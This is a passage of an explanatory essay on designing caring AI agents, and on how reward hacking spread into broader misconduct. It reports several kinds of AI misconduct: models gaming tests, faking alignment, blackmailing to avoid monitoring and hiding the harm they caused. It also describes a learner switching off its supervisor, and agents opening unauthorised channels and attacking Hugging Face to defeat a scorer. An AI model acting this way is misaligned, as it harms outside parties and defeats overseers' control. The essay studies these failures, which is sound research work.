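Training methods already capture parts of care. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what a person does, infers what reward the person seems to pursue, and adopts that reward as its own. For example, a robot could see someone reaching for a cup and hand it to them. Christian sees an aspect of caregiving in this, because the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one. But the same method would make a robot help a compulsive gambler gamble, so the designer has to specify when a caring agent may refuse to help.

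Christian lists several possible grounds for refusal, and they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to move their savings into a betting account:

- An agent that follows its developer's preferences might refuse every such request.
- An agent that acts for the user's future self has to predict whether the user will regret it.
- An agent that serves the user's higher purposes looks at what the user has said about gambling in calmer moments.
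- An agent with its own standard of well-being might refuse even a user who would never regret the bet.

Parents may overrule a toddler on any of these grounds, but adults generally have a right to take unwise risks. An objective modelled on how mothers treat babies would therefore permit far too much interference.

How much authority a carer should have depends on the relationship. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) describe human relationships as combinations of four functions:

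| Function | What it involves | Where people expect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Helping in response to need, without expecting a return | Parents and children, close friends, partners |
| Transaction | Exchanging comparable benefits and keeping count | Customers and sellers |
| Hierarchy | One party having more authority and more responsibility to lead | Bosses and employees, parents and young children |
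| Mating | Finding and keeping sexual partners | Romantic partners |

The same conduct can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. One of their examples is a chatbot that changes the subject when a user confides that they are lonely and depressed. That would be a serious failure in a mental health service but might be acceptable from a maths tutor. An instruction to be caring is therefore too general to determine how either chatbot should respond.

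On this model, "mother" is an odd choice of role. A mother of young children combines strong care with strong authority, and Hinton wants care that leaves the weaker party in control. Friendship, which involves care without hierarchy, might suit many uses better. However, the model describes what people expect of one another, not whether those expectations are good. Earp and colleagues measured these expectations in an American sample and note that norms vary between cultures.

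They also point out that an AI company is involved in almost every relationship between a person and an AI. A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to make them dependent on it. An objective that promotes independence could reward a tutoring agent for what pupils can do without its help a month later. Rousse offers further tests, such as whether a system helps people put their concerns into words or does it for them. These tests would be difficult to turn into a reward, and users might prefer the system that does it for them.

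Finally, the objective has to specify whom the agent cares for. Mothers usually put their own children first, and an agent that similarly cared only for its user would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Caring for people in general requires giving weight to everyone affected, which brings back the problem of measuring and comparing their welfare.

An agent that helps wherever it sees need is also easy to cheat. The small model that Piche and colleagues trained against a larger one learned to lie about its hand, and it could just as easily have learned to exaggerate its user's needs. A caring agent might have to follow transaction norms with other agents, cooperating with those that cooperate and checking what they claim. But those agents also act for people, so if the caring agent punishes one by defecting, the loss falls on a user who may have done nothing wrong.

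## Experiments that build care into an agent

Before Hinton made his proposal in August 2025, two researchers had trained simple agents to feed a hungry partner by making the partner's hunger count as the agents' own. Other researchers have rewarded agents for keeping someone else's options open, or have built agents that cannot choose an action they judge harmful. These experiments use tiny simulated worlds, but researchers can use them to examine what a caring disposition consists of and when it fails.

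### Sharing another agent's distress

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a safe range, which biologists call homeostasis. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave agents a similar task. Each agent has an internal state, such as its energy level, and a set point, the level that it should maintain. Its drive, D, measures how far it is from the set point, and it receives

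reward = β × (D before − D after),

where β is a constant. The agent therefore gains by eating when it is hungry.

The researchers then made one agent's condition matter to another by adding a coupling term:

D = own drive + w × partner's drive.

They set w to 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own.

Their simplest test is based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, decides at each step whether to eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

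The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing food lowers the coupled drive by half the difference, or about 1.47. Passing also leaves the possessor with a 10% risk of losing its own energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. The reduction is larger, so passing is worthwhile. Without the coupling term, passing would carry the same risk and bring no benefit, so the possessor does best by always eating.

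Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor, training each 20 times. One kind could only see the partner's energy level, one only had the coupling term, one had both and one had neither. Possessors without the coupling term rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's energy level. Both kinds with the term kept the pair alive for long periods. Those that could not see the partner's energy level passed food very often, in effect oversupplying the partner. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

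The same contrast appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, but an agent that ran low on energy or had an accident could not move until its partner fed it. Selfish agents did not learn to rescue each other, even though they might have gained from doing so, since either could have an accident.

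In the corridor, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, so the same amount of food lowers it more when an agent is further below its set point. Suppose the possessor is 0.2 below its set point, the partner is 0.8 below, and a piece of food adds 0.1. Eating lowers the coupled drive by 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. Feeding the partner lowers it by half of 0.8² − 0.7², or 0.075, so the partner should get the food. If the partner were only 0.3 below its set point, the possessor would do better to eat.

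### Reading need from expressions

In these experiments, the simulation gave each agent exact information about its partner's condition. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed that information. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then used the same decoder to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

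The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the corridor. Where there are two figures, Yoshida and Man tried two ways of giving the possessor information about its partner's expression.

| Possessor | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

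A partner that starts at its set point and never eats starves after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors probably gave their partners little or nothing. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its estimates were unreliable, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and have not fully explained.

The decoder worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A similar assumption limited the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained to estimate others' rewards from their own. People and software have very different internal states, so an AI system would struggle to infer a person's condition from its own. The expressions were also involuntary, so no agent could fake distress to get more food.

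### Is coupling more than a reward for helping?

The coupled agent receives w times any reduction in its partner's drive. This is much like the weight w on other players' gains in the first section, except that it applies to need instead of points. An agent without the coupling term gets no reward for relieving its partner's hunger, so it unsurprisingly doesn't use information about that hunger. The experiments are still a useful warning that an AI system can describe people's needs accurately without having any motive to help.

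Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the contrast in a different design. Sanyal, an independent engineer, specified the agent's controller by hand instead of training it, so that every step was open to inspection. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one that leads to the best internal state for itself. Its distress is

own shortfall in energy + λ × partner's shortfall,

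where λ (lambda) is the strength of the coupling. Sanyal argues that this differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare, because the partner's need affects the agent's internal state and the agent then looks after only itself. The distinction describes how the controller works, but it need not change what the agent does, since a suitable bonus could produce the same choices.

In a one-step test, the agent starts with 0.55 energy, its partner starts with 0.20, and there is one piece of food. Eating it leaves the agent with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while sharing it leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent switches from eating to sharing when λ reaches about 0.91.

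A second test required the agent to fetch food from one end of a corridor and take it to a partner at the other. As in the first test, seeing the partner's energy made no difference without coupling, but a coupled agent delivered the food on the ninth step. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal disabled only the coupling, and also when the signal about the partner's energy was replaced with an incorrect one. The agent was therefore responding to this partner's need, not just to an extra number in its controller.

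Coupling did not guarantee help. When living and moving used little energy, the agent delivered food at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1. Under medium and heavy energy demands, it did not help at any of these values, even when the partner's distress counted as much as its own. The figure of 0.91 is therefore specific to one starting position. Sanyal's controller is also deterministic, so each result is a single exact outcome and does not measure how reliably an agent would learn to help.

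### Would a vulnerable body lead to care?

Some researchers think agents might come to care for others without a coupling term if they were themselves vulnerable to damage and death. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from two features of living bodies: damage makes it harder to look after oneself, and death is irreversible. They argue that an agent with such a body would try to keep many future options open. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so over a long enough period, keeping those agents healthy would often benefit it. An agent might even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

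Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling experiments in support and interpret the coupling term as a way of extending the self to include others. But the experiments are also evidence that vulnerability alone is not enough. Every agent could starve, and in the field each could be left helpless without its partner, yet the agents helped only when the researchers added the coupling term. Researchers could test whether worlds with stronger mutual dependence or longer time horizons produce a different result.

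An agent that cares about people only while they are useful also gives them little protection once it no longer needs them, which is what worries Hinton. And an agent that wants to survive might resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept this risk but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Their paper outlines a research programme and does not test that comparison.

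### A standard of care that blocks actions

Balogh responds to Hinton by asking how a machine could come to care. In Balogh's simulations, a teacher network called the "mother" trains a learner called the "child" and is then removed. Balogh tests whether the learner still meets the standard of care without the teacher, including when its own task becomes much more rewarding.

In the main simulation, people become thirsty and ask for water, and the learner has two steps to serve each request. The water is sometimes poisoned. The learner can give it to the person, replace it with clean water, or work on its own task for a reward. It can also do a faster version of the task, which gives 1 more reward but uses up the time left for the request. Giving clean water to the right person brings a reward of 3 as thanks.

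The learner's care has three parts:

- A fixed vocabulary of harm grades what happens to people. No harm gets 1, a missed deadline gets 0.2 and poisoning gets 0.
- A learned measure of acceptability scores each action from 0 to 1, counting harm that the action would make unavoidable later.
- A veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5. If they all do, it permits only those with the highest score.

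The learner then chooses the permitted action it expects to bring the most reward. Its own reward trains this choice but never the measure of how acceptable an action is.

An action's correct score is the lower of two numbers: its harm grade now, and the best score that will still be available at the next step. If several situations could follow, the calculation uses the worst one. Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

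| Action | Harm grade now | Score including the future | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 | Blocked |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | Blocked |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Permitted |

With two steps left, the person can wait another step, but if the learner spends it on the ordinary task, the water will still be poisoned and only one step will remain. Giving the person the water would then poison them, and replacing it would use up the last step and miss the deadline. The best score available by then is 0.2, so working on the task now also scores 0.2. Nobody showed the learner how to replace the water, but it worked this out and did so in every run when two steps remained.

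### Why own reward is not enough

Balogh proves that a learner will ignore harm if nothing it learns from depends on what happens to the recipient. If the learner is rewarded only for its own task, and the labels that grade harm appear in neither the reward nor what it sees, then relabelling poisoning as relief would leave every training update unchanged. When Balogh reversed all the labels in the simulation, the learner's policy developed identically.

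The theorem formalizes what Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents illustrated, and it is almost as unsurprising. Balogh notes that it doesn't rule out care emerging from richer training. A language model, for example, learns from text in which people constantly react to harm.

Rewards for helping can give the learner a reason to care, but a larger reward can outweigh them. With 3 in thanks for serving water, the learner prefers its own task once that pays more than 3. Suppose the designer also subtracts a penalty c for harm. The learner then does harm whenever

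reward for its own task > 3 + c.

A penalty of 100 therefore fails once the task pays more than 103.

The designer could instead multiply the value of harmful actions by a number below 1. In Balogh's example, a multiplier of 0.5 fails when a harmful action brings a one-off reward of more than 36, and a multiplier of 0.01 fails above 3,391. A smaller multiplier raises the reward needed for the agent to choose harm, but a large enough reward can still exceed it. The fixed weight on people's welfare in the discussion of Hinton's proposal had the same weakness.

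A penalty can still work if rewards have a known limit. If the value of every action lies between −10 and 10, a penalty above 20 puts every harmful action below every permitted one. A veto doesn't need such a limit, because the learner cannot choose a blocked action however high its value.

Balogh's design resembles LeCun's guardrails more than a maternal instinct, because its veto limits which actions are permitted before the learner's own goals are considered. A mother weighs her concern for her child against her other wishes, although she usually puts the child first.

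### What Balogh's tests found

Later training can accidentally damage a standard of care. To test protection against this, Balogh added a simulation in which the learner privately prepares a reply, then either says it or replaces it. One word counts as harmful if the learner says it to someone. Balogh then trained the networks to represent harmless and harmful replies increasingly alike, so that the two kinds would become hard to tell apart.

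A safeguard checked every proposed update. It accepted an update only if the network still made all the required judgements by a set margin, and otherwise tried a smaller change or rejected the update. In one of three runs, it rejected 72 of 120 updates completely. Without the safeguard, two of the three networks ended up blocking every action in some situations, and the third permitted harmful speech.

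Balogh then tested the protected networks in 486 short episodes, covering every possible starting point with two to four people. In all 270 speech episodes, the networks delivered a reply without the harmful word. In the 216 water episodes, the networks caused no avoidable harm, but 54 episodes began too late for anyone to help safely, and the person did not get water.

Balogh also compared the learned veto with other rules on the 162 distinct starting points:

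| What the rule blocks | Episodes with avoidable harm | Safe replies, out of 90 | Average reward for the learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 144 | 0 | 68.67 |
| Actions that cause more harm than necessary at this step | 18 | 90 | 35.52 |
| Actions that lead to avoidable harm, by exact calculation | 0 | 90 | 22.73 |
| Actions that score too low on the learned measure | 0 | 90 | 22.73 |

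All 18 failures of the short-sighted rule involve working on the ordinary task while the water is poisoned. The learned measure led to the same choices as the exact calculation. But Balogh had given the networks the correct answer for every type of situation and action beforehand, so the result shows that they preserved those judgements without showing that they could judge a new kind of case. Care also reduced the learner's average reward by two thirds.

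Learning from immediate consequences worked less well. In a test Balogh registered in advance, the learner trained its measure on harm at the current step, then faced new people and new kinds of choices. In five runs with the veto, it never poisoned anyone, but in one run it kept missing deadlines it could have met. The learner did not pass the test overall, partly because Balogh had set a limit on harm that no learner could have met.

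Without the veto, learners in three of the five runs still poisoned people at the end of the first phase, even though their measures of acceptability were correct by then. They had picked up bad habits before those measures improved. A correct measure was therefore not enough to stop the poisoning unless it also controlled what the learner did.

### What the guarantees depend on

Balogh's guarantees hold however large the learner's own reward becomes, but they require that:

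- the learner correctly predicts what can follow each action;
- people have specified in advance what counts as harm;
- the learner's description of the world includes every distinction that matters for harm;
- nothing can alter the veto or the safeguard on updates.

Balogh broke the third condition by letting two people ask for clean water at once. The learner's description could still include only one request. With two steps left, it treated doing the ordinary task as safe because there would still be time to serve one person, but there would not be time to serve both. A limited water supply caused similar errors.

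Where a learner gets its information about harm also matters. Balogh gave learners a new action that hid what they had done. A learner trained on reports discovered that hiding its actions produced good reports, and it did so at almost every step. Its recorded harm was zero, while its actual harm was about 22 times the unavoidable level. A learner that judged changes in the person's condition kept harm at the unavoidable level. This protection has a limit, because a learner that could fake the person's relief would still make its harm look lower than it was.

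Bad advice can wear down the measure too. Suppose a share f of its training comes from a source that always gives a score of 1, meaning "everything is fine". A missed deadline should score 0.2, but its score moves towards

0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f.

This reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375. In Balogh's simulation, the standard held at 35% bad advice and failed at 40%. Harm appeared only later, because the learner first had to discover that it could now gain from missing deadlines. A developer who monitored only harm would therefore have noticed the failure late.

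The veto does not protect the supervisor either. When Balogh let the learner switch off its teacher during training, it preferred to do so if the thanks for helping were worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. This did not violate the standard of care, which counted only harm to the people who wanted water. Balogh's design therefore does not solve the problem of an AI system that looks after people but resists their control.

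### Helping without knowing the goal

Coupling and the veto both require a designer to specify what is good or bad for someone. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to avoid this by rewarding a helper for keeping another agent's options open. Most goals are easier to achieve with more options, so giving someone more options will probably help them whatever they want. Hinton's argument that capable agents will seek control uses similar reasoning.

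Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the other agent's options in three ways:

- Discrete choice counts the situations that the agent can reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice also considers how likely each situation is. Four equally likely situations count as 2 bits of choice, but if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, they count as only about 0.24 bits.
- Immediate choice considers only how varied the agent's next action is.

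In one test, a door separates an agent from an apple and stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. The helper isn't told that the agent's goal is to reach the apple. But the agent can reach more places when the door is open, so a helper trained to maximise the agent's options has a reason to stay on the switch. Across three environments, helpers trained this way performed about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better.

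Helping another agent by giving it more choices fits the view that good caregivers support another person's autonomy. But more choices are not always better. Unlocking a medicine cabinet, for example, gives a toddler more choices but also puts the child at risk of poisoning. Franzmeyer and colleagues also found cases where maximising the other agent's choices led to worse results for that agent.

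Later researchers have mostly used empowerment, a related measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it. Someone locked in a room has more empowerment with a key than without one, even if they decide to stay. An assistant can increase its user's empowerment without guessing the user's goals.

But giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. As one everyday example, they describe an assistant that keeps reserving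 scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and changing the objective made a large difference even in the same layout. A designer could therefore include bystanders in the objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of many people, now and in the future, into a fair overall measure. The designer still has to decide what counts as fair, as with the inequity penalties in simulated games.

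### The distance to language models

These methods depend on information that a language model doesn't have. Yoshida and Man's agents have an energy level and a known set point. Balogh's learner chooses among a few actions whose consequences its designer has worked out. A language model receives a request in words and has to infer who is affected, what they need and what the consequences might be. A veto can act only after the model has made these judgements. Balogh leaves open whether large models form the kind of internal description that the guarantees require.

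Harm is also much harder to define in advance outside a simulation. Balogh's speech simulation has one harmful word, but in a real conversation the same sentence can comfort one person and humiliate another. Coupling has a similar problem, since a system rewarded for people's apparent happiness might learn to make them look happy whether or not they are.

The quality of the evidence also varies. Yoshida and Man's 2025 paper appeared in the proceedings of an artificial life conference. Balogh's work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Balogh used AI tools to help draft and check its text, code and mathematics. The code is public, but other researchers have not yet confirmed the proofs.

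The idea of preserving options has come closest to practical use. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that completes the obvious parts of a person's work. The method has the assistant write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold, so it fills in predictable lines and stops when the person could reasonably go in several directions. The person saves effort and still makes the decisions that matter. The method doesn't need a theory of what people want, but it accounts only for the person using the assistant, so it would not prevent the harm to bystanders that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues found.

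## When rewards teach the wrong conduct

Large language models can also hack their rewards, as Balogh's learner did when it hid the harm it caused. A model rewarded for passing software tests can write a program that passes them without working properly. Such cheating can spread to other conduct, and it helped lead OpenAI's agents to attack a real company in July 2026.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

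In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests the models could fool. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models also pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

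In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the wider misconduct. This method is called inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny, who work with the nonprofit Redwood Research, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. In the instructions, they hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the answers the tests expected. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was doing so almost every time by the end.

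Jose and Stastny then looked for misconduct elsewhere. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it. In another, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. An automated auditor also put the model through 101 other scenarios. Misconduct rose as cheating rose, and runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. When the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as those that never learned to cheat.

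In both versions, the same cheating program earned the same reward, so the difference must come from how the prompt described the task. Training probably strengthens whatever made the model likely to take the rewarded action. If a model has learned that cheating is wrong, a tendency to disregard its developers' wishes makes it more likely to cheat, and that tendency also affects how it handles email or trades shares. If the prompt permits cheating, ordinary obedience is enough to make the model cheat. Rewards therefore determine which actions become more common, but the motives they strengthen depend partly on how the model interprets those actions.

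The remedy is less reliable than these results suggest. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Giving models the same permission through documents beforehand also failed, and they ended up worse than with no remedy.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments suggest that the method can hide misconduct as well as reduce it. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, with a prompt that made the conduct acceptable. The models then behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite.

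Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code. Dubiński and colleagues trained on example answers, whereas Anthropic used the method in reinforcement learning. Misconduct was less common in the versions closest to Anthropic's training but did not disappear.

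### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The test's creators think 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended.

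OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, powered the rest.

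These figures on the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood. They found that the agents had cracked the flags within hours, without doing the tasks. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and assumed that a scorer would check their records and reject flags obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

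METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The table shows the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
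| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible because most of the agents sought both the scorer and solutions. However, METR's analysis identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

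The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and adopted the attackers' point of view too readily, and did not have time to check the counts in the table carefully. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

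### Cooperation inside the group, harm outside it

The agents cooperated well with one another. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks. Others set up programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. METR noticed no free riding. The agents also developed norms, such as announcing who was responsible for a shared file and letting others veto a risky step. When agents began mixing one another up, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

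The agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. METR found one that refused entirely because the activity was malicious. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

A small change to the public goods game shows how more cooperation can make the overall result worse. Suppose that each contributed unit, which costs its owner 0.5 and gives the other players 1.5, also costs people outside the group 3. An agent that gives weight w only to its teammates' gains still contributes when w is above one third. But if it gives outsiders the same weight, contributing is worth

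−0.5 + 1.5w − 3w = −0.5 − 1.5w.

This is negative for every w, so the agent keeps its units. If an agent cares only about its teammates, greater concern for them makes it contribute more readily and harm everyone else more.

In collusion, members of a group cooperate at the expense of people outside it, as when sellers fix prices or agents share stolen credentials. Training agents to help their partners can strengthen collusion, as can reputations and punishments that only group members hand out. A developer that measured only how these agents treated one another would rate them highly. To detect the problem, a test has to include people who are harmed by the group's success and cannot respond.

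The group's norms could also protect outsiders. One agent found access to an email account and asked the others whether it should write to a researcher for permission to use a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The same procedure could have stopped the attack if enough agents had been willing to veto it, but most treated the group's approval as sufficient.

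### What training contributed

OpenAI went back through its training records and found that it had rewarded several kinds of conduct that later appeared in the attack.

Resourcefulness was one of them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could not see. It found a weakness in the setup, gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the system it was running on and changed the time. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

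The agents rarely gave up, which made the problem worse. They could be more likely to join the message board and the attack when their task was harder and they reasoned for longer. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, using an official tool for dividing up work. In rare cases, agents in training learned to communicate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and the rewards reinforced this. During the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while an earlier improvised message board was in use.

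These records show that the conduct earned rewards and that some of it grew during training. OpenAI did not compare the research model with one trained without those rewards, so the records do not show how much each quality contributed to the attack. METR did not investigate the effects of training. Jose and Stastny's experiment includes such a comparison, so it is better evidence that rewarded cheating can spread, though in a much simpler setting.

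Instructions and safeguards also affected the agents' behavior. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions reduced the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI ran this test itself and calls such results preliminary.

Some commentary on the attack has gone further than the evidence. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. METR's later reading of their reasoning contradicts this. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent", but he was speaking about OpenAI, not its agents.

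Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

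OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but the contributing factors were more common than the attack itself. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so as well.

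### When agents skip work that protects others

The agents on the message board worked hard to help one another. Agents can also fail by neglecting useful work because someone else gets most of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard when the effort is hard for others to observe. For example, an agent may not check a colleague's plan for danger, because checking takes time and the colleague gets the credit if the plan succeeds.

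*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a game. Two agents each pick an option, and one of each agent's options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying for a query. An agent that queries also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 from a question of its own. The querying agent can then post a warning before both make their final choices.

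Malenfant scripted the partner and varied the agent's share of the team's reward to isolate the incentive. Each query earns the pair a total reward of 1 but lowers the agent's own reward by 0.35 plus the price of the query. At a price of 0.10, the pair gains a net 0.55 from each query, but the agent gains only if its share is above 45%.

Three models followed this calculation closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query when its share was slightly too small to offset the loss from querying, and always did when its share was slightly larger. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, but over the whole experiment it still queried in 46% of the cases where it lost by doing so. Claude Fable 5 queried in 98% of such cases. Both Claude models understood the payoffs perfectly, and in some of their explanations they put the other agent's safety first.

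However, whether Fable helped depended on the situation. In the full game, without a scripted partner, it queried in 6% of episodes when a query cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any query cost. Results from one version of a dilemma can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both involve the same choice.

Malenfant also used a program to rewrite the models' prompts for higher scores. With Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents making a query fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the game, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new prompt exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to 0% with the pattern reversed. The score had rewarded safe outcomes, and the agents had stopped making the checks that would keep them safe when conditions changed.

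### Would better rewards solve the problem?

These failures may come from faults in particular rewards, which a more careful designer would correct. Models that Jose and Stastny trained on a version of their coding tasks without the loopholes did not develop the wider misconduct. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen.

Malenfant's replacement for the team score, CREDIT, also helped. It runs the same situation several times, with different hidden dangers and with and without a query. It credits the query only for the difference it made, minus a penalty for making it. A prompt that relies on guessing gains nothing, because the guess fails when the danger moves. Prompts written with CREDIT kept the agents checking under all three patterns of danger. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 then did nearly everything right, while three smaller models still often failed to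 use the warnings they received.

CREDIT works because the designer knows where the danger is, knows which route the agents should take and can replay the episode. Few real tasks meet these conditions. OpenAI trains on so many tasks that some inevitably contain errors. It also sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to tell ingenuity from cheating.

Impossible tasks are a particular difficulty, because an honest agent can never earn the reward for solving one. Suppose that successful cheating earns 1, detected cheating costs p, and admitting defeat earns r. If the agent expects to escape detection with probability q, it gains by cheating when

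q > (r + p) / (1 + p).

If r and p are both zero, any chance of success is enough. If r is 0.3 and p is 1, the chance must exceed 65%. But a large reward for admitting defeat gives agents a reason to declare hard tasks impossible when developers want them to persist.

Stricter checking also has a drawback. The agents in July believed they faced a strict scorer and responded by trying to defeat it, which in the formula means trying to raise q. Better rewards can make cheating less common, but an agent still willing to cheat may try to defeat the checking system, and the people who run that system then need protection too.

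### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan combines new training with controls that do not depend on the agents' motives. It is adding data about unauthorised access and harm to third parties early in training, which is similar to training on written accounts of well-behaved AI. In reinforcement learning, it is extending the use of models that detect and penalise misconduct, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. It is also training and testing agents to deal with other agents over unverified channels, which directly addresses the message board problem.

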